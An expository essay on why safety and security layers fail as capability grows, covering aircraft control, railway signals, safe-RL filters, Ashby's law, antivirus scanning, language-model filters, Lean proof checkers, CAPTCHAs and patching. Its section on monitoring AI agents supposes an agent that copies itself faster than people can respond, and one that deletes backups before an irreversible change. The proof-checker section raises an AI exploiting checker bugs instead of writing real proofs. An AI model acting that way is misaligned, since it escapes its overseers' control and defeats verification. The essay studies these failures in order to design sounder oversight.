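The calculations so far put no limit on how hard the layer can push. Real layers have a maximum force, *U*. A deviation of size *y* that grows at rate *a* pushes the system away from the safe point with force *ay*, and the layer can reverse the motion only while *ay* is less than *U*. Any deviation larger than *U*/*a* will keep growing even if the layer responds instantly at full strength. Doubling the growth rate halves the range from which the system can recover.

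Limits on how fast the controls can move have a similar effect. In Stein's simulations of the X-29, small commands produce stable movements, but slightly larger ones drive the control surfaces to their maximum speed and send the aircraft out of control. Unstable oscillations of this kind destroyed a prototype of the Swedish JAS-39 fighter in February 1989. Engineers redesigned the control program, but a second aircraft crashed for similar reasons in August 1993. The JAS-39 was only about half as unstable as the X-29, so engineers could not have told from the growth rate alone which aircraft was in more danger.

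Stein also discusses the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. The reactor was stable at its normal power of 3,200 megawatts but unstable at low power, where more steam strengthened the reaction, which then produced more steam. The rules therefore prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts. During a test, operators ran the reactor at 200 megawatts. When power began to rise, the automatic controller drove in all three available banks of control rods at full speed, but they moved too slowly and had too little effect to stop the rise.

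Stein estimates a growth rate of 1.5 to 2 per second from the final surge. This is slow enough that even a person with a 0.2-second delay could have responded in time with a sufficiently powerful control, so the delay in noticing the problem was not decisive. The operators had also switched off two sets of automatic shutdown circuits, which Stein argues would have saved the plant. Chernobyl thus had one safety layer that was too slow for the reactor's condition and others that were switched off.

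### Stopping distance and railway signals

A train can become too fast for its safety layer to stop it in time, even though it doesn't run away exponentially. At speed *v* and a constant braking rate *b*, its stopping distance is *v*²/2*b*, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. A train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop from 160 km/h and about 5 kilometres from 300 km/h. A reaction delay of 0.2 seconds adds only 17 metres at the higher speed, so a quicker driver would hardly help.

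The distance at which a driver can read a signal does not increase with train speed. If it is 500 metres, a driver who first learns of an obstruction from a red signal can stop in time only from speeds up to 95 km/h. Railways alert drivers earlier by placing warning signals further back. Part 236 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires US railroads to space their signals so that a train can obey each one by starting an ordinary rather than emergency brake application at the signal before it.

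Extra signals solve the problem of distance, but the driver still has to read each one before passing it. A driver who can see a signal from 500 metres away has 11 seconds to read it at 160 km/h and 6 seconds at 300 km/h. In a brochure on high-speed rail, UIC (2012), the International Union of Railways puts the limit for trackside signals at 200 km/h. Above that speed, drivers may not always see them in time, so the signals have to appear in the cab.

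National rules set their limits at different speeds and require different equipment. According to a paper by the research service of the German Bundestag, lines where trains may exceed 80 km/h must have a system for stopping them automatically. Above 160 km/h, the system must also be able to guide the train, which in practice has meant continuous instructions in the cab, according to the German railway magazine Deine Bahn (2021). The Austrian rule has the same 160 km/h limit, according to the legal website JUSLINE.

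Until the end of 2015, US railroads that allowed trains to run at 80 mph or more had to install cab signals, an automatic train stop or automatic train control. Since then they have needed positive train control, a more comprehensive system that can intervene automatically, unless the regulator approves one of the older systems.

| Permitted speed | Stopping distance at 0.7 m/s² | Rule or recommendation |
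|---|---|---|
| Over 80 km/h | 0.35 km | Germany: automatic stopping |
| 80 mph (129 km/h) or more | 0.9 km | US: cab signals, train stop or train control until 2015, normally positive train control since |
| Over 160 km/h | 1.4 km | Germany and Austria: automatic stopping and guidance |
| Over 200 km/h | 2.2 km | UIC: signals in the cab |

The rules set different limits, 160 and 200 km/h, which suggests that no sharp physical boundary separates readable signals from unreadable ones. But each rule sets in advance a speed at which trackside signals are no longer enough. Cab signals also change how capacity grows with speed. A cab display can show the state of the line several kilometres ahead, while a trackside signal gives the driver information at one place.

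### A safety layer that looks one step ahead

In reinforcement learning, a program called a policy learns by trial and reward which actions to take. This is risky on real machines, because the policy tries bad actions before it learns to avoid them. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal et al., 2018) proposed adding a "safety layer" between the policy and the machine.

The layer monitors one or more safety signals, such as the distance to a wall. For each proposed action, it predicts a signal's next value by adding a term proportional to the action to the signal's current value. A neural network trained on recorded data estimates how strongly the action affects the signal in each situation. If the predicted value crosses the limit, the layer substitutes the nearest action that would keep the signal within bounds. When only one limit is involved, a short formula gives the substitute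 action, so the check is very fast.

This works well if the action directly controls the quantity that matters. Suppose a robot arm moves at most a centimetre per step and can stop between steps. The layer can let the arm come within a millimetre of the wall and then refuse the next movement. Momentum changes this, because an action may barely affect the machine's position now but still determine where it will be two seconds later.

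A vehicle is moving at 12 metres per second towards a wall 10 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second squared. It needs 12²/(2 × 5) = 14.4 metres to stop, so a collision is already certain. A safety layer that looks 0.1 seconds ahead predicts that the vehicle will be 8.8 metres from the wall, so it detects no violation and allows the action. If the policy keeps the speed constant, the layer allows seven more actions and first rejects one after 0.8 seconds, when the wall is 0.4 metres away.

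At that point the formula requires an impossible action. Braking at rate *u* for 0.1 seconds changes the position by only 0.005*u* metres, so avoiding the wall within one step would take 160 metres per second squared, 32 times what the brakes can deliver. The vehicle hits the wall at 11.8 metres per second. Full braking from 10 metres would have reduced the impact speed to 6.6 metres per second.

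A vehicle that keeps its speed until the layer intervenes needs at least *v*/2*b* seconds of warning, which is 1.2 seconds here. A look-ahead of 0.1 seconds is enough, at best, for speeds up to 1 metre per second. Faster computing would not fix this, because a layer that ran a hundred times a second and still checked one step ahead would look only 0.01 seconds ahead. Adding a fixed safety margin in front of the wall helps only up to a certain speed. A margin of 5 metres, for example, provides enough braking distance up to about 7 metres per second.

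### Checking whether the system can still stop

The layer should check whether the vehicle could still stop after the proposed action, rather than whether it will hit the wall in the next step. A set of states is *invariant* if the available controls can keep the system inside it indefinitely. For the vehicle, the largest such set contains every combination of speed *v* and distance *d* for which *v*² is at most 2*bd*. At 12 metres per second and 10 metres from the wall, *v*² is 144 and 2*bd* is 100, so the vehicle is outside the set. A layer that rejects any action leading out of the set would have started braking at least 14.4 metres from the wall.

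This fixes the example and keeps the check simple, since the layer still looks only one step ahead. The hard part is finding the set. The formula depends on the braking rate, and if a wet floor reduces that rate from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, a vehicle that starts braking 14.4 metres from the wall hits it at 5.4 metres per second. A designer can assume weaker brakes, but then the layer will also intervene unnecessarily on dry floors. The sensors also need enough range. With a range of 10 metres and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle can't safely exceed 10 metres per second, and doubling the braking rate would raise that limit only to about 14. For a machine with many joints or complicated aerodynamics, nobody may be able to write the set down.

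*Control barrier functions* limit how fast a system may approach the boundary. The designer chooses a function *h* that is positive in safe states and requires it to fall no faster than some multiple of its current value, so the system must approach more slowly as it gets closer. If *h* is the distance to the wall, it falls at the vehicle's speed, which braking does not change instantly, so the condition does not restrict which action to take.

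A *high-order* control barrier function applies the requirement again to the condition itself, until the action appears in it. With the same multiplier α at both stages, the vehicle must brake at a rate of at least

2α*v* − α²*d*

This takes almost no computing, and the designer does not need to know the whole invariant set. But the formula doesn't include the maximum braking rate. If the vehicle travels at constant speed until the condition requires it to brake, and then brakes exactly as required, the demand peaks at α*v*/*e*, where *e* is about 2.72. For brakes limited to 5 metres per second squared, this gives:

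| α (per second) | Distance at which braking starts from 12 m/s | Peak braking required (m/s²) | Highest speed the brakes can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 m | 2.2 | 27 m/s |
| 1 | 24 m | 4.4 | 14 m/s |
| 2 | 12 m | 8.8 | 7 m/s |

A low α makes the vehicle slow down long before it has to. A high α lets it work close to the wall, but the layer may then require more braking than the vehicle can provide, so that no available action satisfies the condition. This can happen even when the vehicle could still stop. With α at 1, a vehicle moving at 12 metres per second and suddenly facing a wall 15 metres away would have to brake at 9 metres per second squared, although full braking at 5 would stop it with 0.6 metres to spare. Designers therefore have to specify what the layer does when it finds no permitted action, and full braking is an obvious choice here. An aircraft or a walking robot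 may not have such a simple fallback.

*Predictive safety filters* account for the limits of the controls from the start. Before accepting an action, the filter searches for a sequence of later actions that would bring the system to a known safe state, such as standing still. If it finds one, it allows the action and stores the sequence as a backup. If it doesn't, it carries out the next step of the previous backup. If the model is accurate and the system started with a valid backup, the filter always has a safe action available.

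The filter needs more computation as speed increases. The vehicle takes 2.4 seconds to stop from 12 metres per second, so the filter must plan 24 steps of 0.1 seconds. At 24 metres per second, it must plan 48. A filter that still planned only 24 steps would find no way to stop from the higher speed and would prevent the vehicle from accelerating that far. This is much better than failing to detect the wall, although people may be tempted to loosen a filter that keeps holding the machine back. The search also takes time. If it takes 0.05 seconds, a vehicle moving at 12 metres per second travels 0.6 metres before the search finishes, and the filter's plan must allow for this delay.

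*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* does most of its computation before the machine runs. The designer divides the possible states into a grid and marks the cells that count as failures. A program then works backwards through time to find every state from which failure is unavoidable, even with the best possible action. It can include disturbances by assuming they always push in the worst direction. For the vehicle, this recovers the boundary *v*² = 2*bd* without anyone deriving it, and the same procedure works for systems where no formula exists. While the machine is running, the layer only has to look up the machine's current state in the stored results.

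But the grid grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the system. With 100 points per dimension, a grid for the vehicle's speed and distance has 10,000 cells. A system with six dimensions needs 10¹² cells, or 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. A rigid aircraft has twelve dimensions, for its position, its orientation and the rates at which they change, so its grid would need 10²⁴ cells. Engineers can use a neural network to approximate the result without a grid, but they have to show that the approximation is accurate near the boundary, where an error matters most. They also have to redo the calculation if the machine changes, for example if it carries a heavier load.

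None of these methods can prevent a crash once the vehicle is 10 metres from the wall and travelling at 12 metres per second. They work by keeping the vehicle out of that situation, so they must be active from the start and cover the whole range of speeds.

### Monitoring that reports after an AI agent has acted

Some monitors for AI agents read a record of the agent's actions and alert a person if something looks wrong. Suppose an agent takes one action every two seconds, the monitor reads the record every ten minutes, and the person needs five minutes to respond. The agent can take up to 450 actions between a mistake and the response. A newer agent that takes five actions a second can take up to 4,500, even if the monitor is just as good at recognising mistakes.

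The delay matters more if the activity multiplies. Suppose an agent copies itself and the number of agents doubles every five minutes. By the time a person acts on a fifteen-minute-old report of one agent, eight are running, and shutting down only the one in the report leaves seven. The product of growth rate and delay is about 2, well above the limit for corrections proportional to an old reading. The person would need a way to stop all the copies at once, including any missing from the report.

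If an agent has sent a confidential file to a stranger, even an immediate report is too late. Preventing this requires a check before the action takes effect. But a check that evaluates each action separately has the same weakness as the one-step safety layer. An agent might delete old backups to free disk space and then start a risky change to a database. Each action could pass on its own, but if the database change failed, nobody could undo it without the backups. A better check would test whether the operator could still restore the system after the proposed action.

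Developers can also make recovery easier, for example by taking snapshots, delaying outgoing messages and holding irreversible actions until a person approves them. Waiting for approval slows the task down. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and waits five minutes for each of ten approvals, the task takes 50 minutes longer. At one action every two seconds, the actions themselves would take about 33 minutes. At five actions a second, they would take just over three minutes, and the agent would spend almost the whole task waiting.

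## Layers that take in less information than they need

A safety layer can respond quickly and forcefully enough but still fail because it can't distinguish situations that call for different responses. A kitchen smoke alarm reacts within seconds, but it sounds the same for burnt toast as for a burning curtain. The problem grows with capability because a wider range of system behaviour means the layer has more situations to tell apart. Control theorists have worked out exactly how much information a layer needs for some systems, but nobody has done this for computer viruses or language models. Mathematicians have, however, proved that some kinds of perfect detection are impossible.

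### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who studied control in machines and animals, described regulation with a table. The disturbance fixes the row, the regulator's response fixes the column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. Suppose a storeroom warms by 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees on a given day, and its cooler removes 2 degrees when it is on:

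| Warming that day | Result with cooler off | Result with cooler on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the owner turns the cooler on only when the room warms by 2 or 3 degrees, the room always ends up 0 or 1 degree above its target. No choice of settings gives the same temperature every day.

*Ashby's law* explains why. It applies to tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice, so the same response to two different disturbances always leads to different outcomes. With *D* disturbances and *R* responses, at least *D*/*R* different outcomes remain, however well the regulator chooses. This is because each disturbance leads to one combination of response and outcome, and two disturbances can't share a combination without repeating an outcome in one column. The *D* disturbances therefore lead to *D* different combinations. *R* responses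 and *O* outcomes allow at most *R* × *O* combinations, so *O* must be at least *D*/*R*. For the storeroom, the minimum is 4/2 = 2.

A safety layer rarely has to produce one exact outcome. If *m* outcomes are harmless, it needs at least *D*/*m* responses to handle *D* disturbances. The on-off cooler can protect goods that tolerate 1 degree of warming against up to four disturbances. If a hotter climate brings days with 0 to 7 degrees of warming, the same goods need a cooler with at least four settings, such as 0, 2, 4 and 6 degrees. In this example, the range of disturbances represents the system's capability.

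The layer also needs a sensor that can tell the disturbances apart. If the thermometer shows only "warm" or "hot", a cooler with four settings can match only two of them to the weather, and adding more settings won't help unless the thermometer also improves.

### What the law does not prove

The law gives only a minimum, so a layer can meet it and still fail. Four settings that all heat the storeroom meet the minimum as well as four that cool it. The law is also a fact about tables, so no experiment could refute it. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook other ways to build a controller.

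One such way is to make many disturbances lead to the same outcome before the regulator does anything. Suppose the storeroom has thick walls, so that 0 or 1 degree of warming leaves it at its target and 2 or 3 degrees leave it 1 degree too warm. Each outcome now occurs twice in a column, and the minimum number of outcomes falls from 4/2 to 4/(2 × 2) = 1. A cooler that removes 1 degree can keep the room at its target every day. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* includes this effect, called buffering, as a constant *K*. With each count expressed as a logarithm *V*, the law becomes

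*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses) − *K*

People often quote a stronger version, in which a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. According to the same page, this version does not hold in general. The page's example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

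A relief valve has one response, opening, which lowers the pressure whatever produced the gas. Under Ashby's law it therefore needs little variety in its responses, and its limit is the amount of gas it can pass. Principia Cybernetica Web advises designers always to maximise the variety of a system's responses because the possible disturbances are unlimited, but that doesn't follow from the law. Where buffering is enough, extra responses mainly add parts that someone has to audit.

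### The data-rate theorem

Ashby's table covers a single round. In a dynamic system, any error left after one step grows before the next, so the layer needs a steady supply of information.

Suppose a deviation grows by a factor *a* at each step, and a sensor sends the controller one of *M* possible messages per step. If the controller knows only that the deviation lies in an interval of width *w*, a message can narrow the interval to *w*/*M* at best, and one step later it has grown to *aw*/*M*. The controller's uncertainty therefore shrinks only if *M* is larger than *a*. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) prove in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that setting *M* to the smallest whole number above *a* is both necessary and sufficient to stabilize the system, even when random disturbances are occasionally very large.

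Most systems can move in more than one way. In a linear system, each independent motion has an *eigenvalue*, whose size is the factor by which that motion grows per step. Motions that shrink by themselves need no information. For the others, the factors multiply, so the bits add up. This gives the *data-rate theorem*:

bits per step > log₂|λ₁| + log₂|λ₂| + …

where the sum covers the unstable eigenvalues λ.

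If a system has eigenvalues 2 and 4, their base-2 logarithms are 1 and 2, so the channel must carry more than 3 bits per step. If the controller's uncertainty is drawn as a square with sides of length 1, after one step it becomes a 2 by 4 rectangle with an area of 8.

Two bits distinguish only four cases, so no code can divide the uncertain area of 8 into pieces smaller than 2 on average. That is twice the area at the start of the step, so after ten steps the area is 1,024 times as large. The designer could use both bits on the faster motion and hold it steady, but the uncertainty in the slower one would then double at every step. A stronger motor can't help, because the controller doesn't know which way to push.

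Three bits distinguish eight cases and cut the rectangle into eight squares of the original size. Without disturbances, the uncertainty would stay constant. Real systems have disturbances, and each adds a little uncertainty that the channel has no spare capacity to remove, so the total still grows without limit. The result of Kostina and colleagues implies that this system needs nine possible messages, or about 3.17 bits per step.

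A very simple sensor is enough for slower systems. If a deviation less than doubles at each step, one bit will do, and it only has to tell the controller which side of the target the system is on. But performance deteriorates well before the threshold. The formulas in the same paper give these figures for a one-bit sensor:

| Growth per step | Largest lasting deviation, as a multiple of the largest disturbance | Share of messages the controller can lose |
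|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 74% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 41% |
| 1.9 | 20 | 7% |
| 1.99 | 200 | 0.7% |
| 2 | no limit | none |

The middle column assumes that no messages are lost and that disturbances have a maximum size. The last column assumes that losses are fairly evenly spaced. An operator who watched only whether the system stayed stable would see no failure at 1.9, although the deviations would be five times as large as at 1.5. Growing deviations are a warning sign that appears before breakdown.

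A constant delay makes the deviations larger but does not change the number of messages the controller needs. A fixed measuring scale is a more serious problem. Kostina and colleagues cite a result by Nair and Evans for disturbances that have no maximum size. Eventually one of them pushes the system so far beyond the scale that the controller can't recover, however finely the scale is divided. A sensor can avoid this by widening its scale after a large disturbance and narrowing it later. Even a one-bit sensor can do this by occasionally using a message to report whether the system is still within the expected range.

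These exact figures apply to linear systems, where staying near a point, staying within a region and recovering from anywhere all lead to the same data rate. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) notes that these are fundamentally different problems in nonlinear systems.

### Antivirus signatures

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Early antivirus scanners recognised a virus by its *signature*, a short sequence of bytes from its code. When analysts obtained a new virus, they looked for a sequence that every copy contained and ordinary programs did not. They added it to a list and sent the list to customers, whose scanners searched each file for every sequence on the list. A given 16-byte sequence has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of appearing at a particular place in random data. Program code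 is not random, so analysts also tested each signature on clean files.

Sixteen bytes is very little information about a program of several thousand, but it was enough as long as viruses made exact copies of themselves, because one entry on the list matched every copy. The scanner only had to recognise a program that somebody had already identified as harmful, rather than recognise harmful behaviour.

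Around 1990, virus writers began to release *polymorphic* viruses, which encrypt most of their code differently in each copy and also vary the short routine that decrypts it. A 32-bit key alone allows about 4.3 billion versions of the encrypted part. All the versions do the same damage, but they may share no sequence of bytes that a scanner could use as a signature. A scanner that had needed one signature per virus could now need billions, and analysts could still add them only one at a time.

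Antivirus companies responded by giving the scanner more information. It ran a suspicious program in a simulated computer, waited for the program to decrypt itself, and searched the decrypted code for a signature. This took longer, and the scanner had to stop at some point, so it could miss programs that decrypted themselves after that. *Metamorphic* viruses later rewrote all their code in each copy, which left no constant sequence to find even after decryption.

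Current security products check what programs do as well as what they contain. A program that suddenly starts encrypting hundreds of documents is suspicious whatever its bytes are. The products also check how many other computers have the same file, and they use statistical models trained on large collections of harmful and harmless programs. Signatures no longer work as the main defence, but they remain in use because they need little computing power and reliably stop exact copies of old viruses.

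Some organisations use an *allowlist*, a list of the programs that may run. The computer blocks everything else, including a virus that has changed its form. The organisation only has to keep the list up to date with the software it uses, which it can control. But staff have to wait for approval of new programs, and an approved program can still do harm if it has a flaw or runs instructions from a document.

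### Cohen's proof

Several years before polymorphic viruses appeared, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that perfect virus detection is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a detector could always tell correctly whether a program is a virus. A programmer could then write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the detector classifies it as harmless, and does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus. The detector would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave, so a perfect detector can't exist.

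The theorem rules out a detector that catches every virus and never blocks a harmless program. A detector can still catch every virus if it also blocks some harmless programs, and an allowlist comes close to doing this. The proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory. On a real computer, a detector could in principle try every possible state, but this is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states.

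Signature scanners worked well for years after Cohen published his theorem, and broke down when viruses became capable of changing their form. The theorem explains why no later scanner could solve the problem for good by classifying every program correctly, but it applies to primitive viruses as much as to sophisticated ones, so it did not predict when signatures would fail.

### Filters for language models

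Developers put filters before and after language models to stop harmful requests and answers. The simplest filter is a list of banned words. It misses harmful requests that are worded differently, and it blocks a nurse who asks how to treat an overdose. Most developers therefore use a *classifier*, a program trained on examples to estimate whether a text is harmful. It can recognise many phrasings of the same request, including some that were not in the examples.

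A filter usually has only two responses, to allow or to block. Two can be enough under Ashby's law, despite the endless variety of things people can type, because blocking produces the same harmless outcome whatever the request was. But the filter may lack the information to decide when to block. If it reads each message separately, it can't detect a request that is harmful only in light of earlier messages, however capable it is. Showing it the whole conversation solves that problem but takes more computing.

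Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, that a filter with much less computing power than the model it protects can't catch every harmful request.

Like Cohen's theorem, this result concerns the worst case. It doesn't give the proportion of harmful requests that a particular filter misses, and a filter could stop nearly all real misuse while remaining imperfect in theory. The result differs from Cohen's theorem in that it depends on a gap in capability between the filter and the model, which widens when a developer keeps the same filter but moves to larger models. A filter with as much computing power as the model would close the gap, but it might double the computation needed for each answer and would no longer be a simple layer. For some uses, developers can restrict the input instead, as with a bank's assistant that accepts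 only choices from a menu and so leaves its filter almost nothing to interpret.

### Why proof checkers keep working

A simple program can sometimes check the work of a much more capable one, and proof checkers are the best example.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Someone reading one line per second without a break would need more than six months to read it. The next day, the communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

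They relied on the *kernel*, which *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) calls a "small trusted component". It contains the rules of Lean's logic and checks whether each step of a proof follows from them. Several groups have written their own versions, so users can check a proof with more than one. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the checker nanoda accepted the whole proof in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Breitner's checker con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64.

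This works partly because the specification is complete. The Riemann hypothesis is that wherever the zeta function (a function of complex numbers) equals zero, the real part of the input is ½, apart from the known exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on. Its formal statement takes up two lines, and Lean's library defines every term in it, down to the basic rules of logic. Whether a proof establishes this statement doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, why, or what anyone will do with it.

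The burden of proof also lies on the AI, the stronger party. It had to find the argument and write out every step, while the kernel only had to check that each step followed the rules. If a checker can't confirm a step, it does not accept the proof, whereas a virus scanner will often let through a file it can't analyse. Sutherland reports that the versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, that came with Lean gave no verdict on the proof because they did not support one construction in it. Newer versions later accepted it.

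The checker's work therefore depends on the length of the proof rather than the skill of the prover, and the same rules apply to a student and a very large AI model. The checker also receives all the information it needs. The exported proof was about 62 gigabytes, whereas a virus scanner might judge a program by 16 bytes.

Computer scientists have used the same arrangement to get around limits like Cohen's. With *proof-carrying code*, a program comes with a proof that it obeys a stated rule, such as never accessing memory outside its own area. No checker can decide for every possible program whether it obeys such a rule, but checking a supplied proof is routine. The drawback is that the computer rejects harmless programs that come without a proof.

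### Where proof checking can fail

The rules stay the same, but the programs that apply them may contain errors. In July 2026 the official kernel and an outdated version of nanoda both accepted a false proof produced with AI assistance. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), found in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that unrelated bugs in the two programs had let the proof through. The developers of nanoda had already fixed theirs, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Lean's team fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving the report.

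Breitner attributes the sudden run of bugs found in 2026 to AI models that had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although he had not seen one do so without being asked. Stronger AI systems meant that the proof checkers had to be more reliable, because a rare bug matters more when someone can search for it efficiently.

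The response was to prove the checkers correct. Under Breitner's close supervision, an AI wrote the checker con-leche and a proof that con-leche can't accept a false theorem as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that errors could still come from the software that translates con-leche into machine instructions. Breitner therefore used AI to produce con-ron, a version in another programming language, which is very unlikely to have the same problem. For the Riemann hypothesis, the community also ran the checkers on an exported file that contained only the proof, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere with them.

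Size is a more ordinary limit. De Moura reports that people are already proposing mathematical libraries of more than a billion lines, which are too large for the current method of checking with separate programs. At the Riemann proof's ratio of file size to lines, the exported file for such a library would be about 3.6 terabytes. His team is working on more compact files and ways to recheck only the parts that have changed.

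The hardest problem is checking whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a valid proof of it. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

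The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Lean's library, and experts had examined it carefully. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before the proof existed. Other subjects are less well prepared. Xena notes that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, depends on over 10,000 lines of definitions outside the main library. A checker can't tell whether those definitions are the intended ones, so people have to read them.

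Translating a whole argument is harder still. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that an AI can turn a written proof into a formal one that passes the check but makes a different argument, so the check gives no assurance about the written proof. The paper also proves that faithful translation is in general harder than any computational problem, because ordinary mathematical writing contains ambiguities that someone has to resolve. The Riemann proof avoided this difficulty because the community had to trust only the two-line statement and the formal proof.

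### Safety goals without a complete specification

Ambiguity causes far more trouble in a rule such as "do not help anyone cause serious harm" than it does in mathematics. Whether an answer about a drug's lethal dose is harmful depends on who is asking, what else they know and what they will do next, and most of those facts are not in the text that a filter reads. People also disagree about which harms are serious. Nobody can write such a rule in two lines with every term defined, so a model can't supply a proof that its answer satisfies the rule.

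Some safety properties have precise specifications. An operating system can stop an AI agent from writing outside one folder, and a railway system can check that a train is going slowly enough to stop in time. The folder rule works equally well on weak and strong agents, provided the operating system has no flaw they can exploit. The railway check is reliable only if the train can brake at least as hard as the system assumes.

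Precise rules like these usually cover only part of what people want. An agent that never writes outside its folder can still put a false report inside it. A developer could require the agent to give a source for every claim, and reject any report that contains an unsourced claim. A program can check that each source exists and contains the quoted words, but a person or model has to judge whether the sources support the conclusion, and may be less capable than the agent that wrote the report.

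## Security layers that work by making attacks costly

Some security layers are designed to make attacks take more time, skill or money than most attackers will spend, rather than to stop every attack. Such a layer can stop working even if no one finds a flaw in it, because attacks only have to become quicker, easier or less expensive.

### Barriers and friction

A *barrier* is a layer that an attacker can't pass without a particular secret or a flaw in the layer. *Friction* only costs the attacker time, skill or money. A bank card's four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. If a cash machine allowed unlimited guesses, the PIN would be friction, because a patient thief would always get in eventually. A machine that keeps the card after three wrong guesses leaves the thief a chance of 3 in 10,000 against a random PIN, and patience no longer helps. (A long encryption key is strictly friction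 too, but trying every key would take so long that engineers treat it as a barrier.)

Let *c* be the cost of an attempted attack, *p* its chance of success and *G* the gain if it succeeds. Leaving aside the risk of arrest, the attack pays when

*c* < *pG*

A barrier pushes the chance of success, *p*, close to zero, so that even a nearly free attempt is hardly worth making, whereas friction raises the attacker's cost, *c*. Suppose a small firm would pay a $20,000 ransom and an attack on it has a 5% chance of success, giving an expected gain of $1,000. An attacker who needs 20 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour would spend $2,000, so the firm is safe because attacking it would lose money. The attack would break even if its cost halved to $1,000. If better tools cut the work to eight hours, the cost falls to $800 and the attack becomes profitable, even though the firm's defences haven't changed.

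Software barriers also depend to some extent on the effort an attack takes. A barrier with an undiscovered flaw holds only until somebody finds the flaw, which takes time and skill. Making flaws easier to find therefore threatens barriers that have them, as well as defenses that rely on friction.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as typing a distorted word, that a website uses to keep out automated programs. Yahoo adopted one in the early 2000s, when spammers' programs were opening free e-mail accounts in bulk. In 2003 the computer scientist Luis von Ahn and three colleagues described how to base such tests on tasks that computers could not yet do. They pointed out that anyone who wrote a program to pass one would have advanced artificial intelligence.

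The same year, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik at Berkeley presented a program that read the words in Yahoo's test 92% of the time. Websites responded with heavier distortion. In 2011 a Stanford team tried its own program on puzzles from 15 websites and beat those from 13, counting a site's puzzles as beaten if the program solved at least 1% of them. A 1% success rate can be enough because a program that fails can try again, so it needs about 100 tries per account.

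Cheap human labour defeated CAPTCHAs for many purposes before AI did. Researchers in San Diego found in 2010 that commercial services were solving them by hand for about $1 per thousand. Suppose a thousand fake accounts earn a spammer $5. The spammer makes a profit at that price, but would lose money hiring a worker who earns $12 an hour and takes ten seconds per puzzle, which comes to $33 per thousand.

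AI then removed the advantage that people had over programs at solving CAPTCHAs. Google announced in 2014 that its software could read the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. In a 2023 study by Andrew Searles and colleagues, people typed distorted text correctly only 50 to 84% of the time and took 9 to 15 seconds. A year later, a program built by researchers at ETH Zurich solved every picture puzzle it met in Google's newer test, where earlier programs had solved about 70%. Once programs read distorted text better than people, adding more distortion makes the test worse because it shuts out people before programs.

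Many websites now check a visitor's browser and behaviour instead. Programs can imitate both at some cost, so these checks are also a form of friction. They still deter anyone who would have to spend more on the imitation than an account is worth to them.

### The race to install patches

When a software company publishes a *patch*, a fix for a security flaw, it also tells attackers that the flaw exists. Until users install the patch, their main protection is the time attackers need to build an *exploit*, a working attack that uses the flaw. This delay used to be long. The Slammer worm spread in January 2003, six months after Microsoft published the patch that would have stopped it. WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, came two months after the patch for the flaw it used.

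Mandiant, a security company, has estimated the average time from a patch to the first known attack, for flaws that attackers did go on to exploit. On the defenders' side, Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of their cases of flaws that a US government list marks as exploited. If the unpatched share keeps halving every 55 days, these figures give:

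| Period | Average days until first attack | Share still unpatched by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 | 45% |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 | 57% |
| 2021–22 | 32 | 67% |
| 2023 | 5 | 94% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because Mandiant and Verizon looked at different sets of flaws and patching does not follow such a smooth curve in practice. But it shows that a patching routine can become less effective even if it doesn't change. To keep the unpatched share the same in 2023 as in 2018, organisations would have needed to fix half of their cases in 4.4 days instead of 55.

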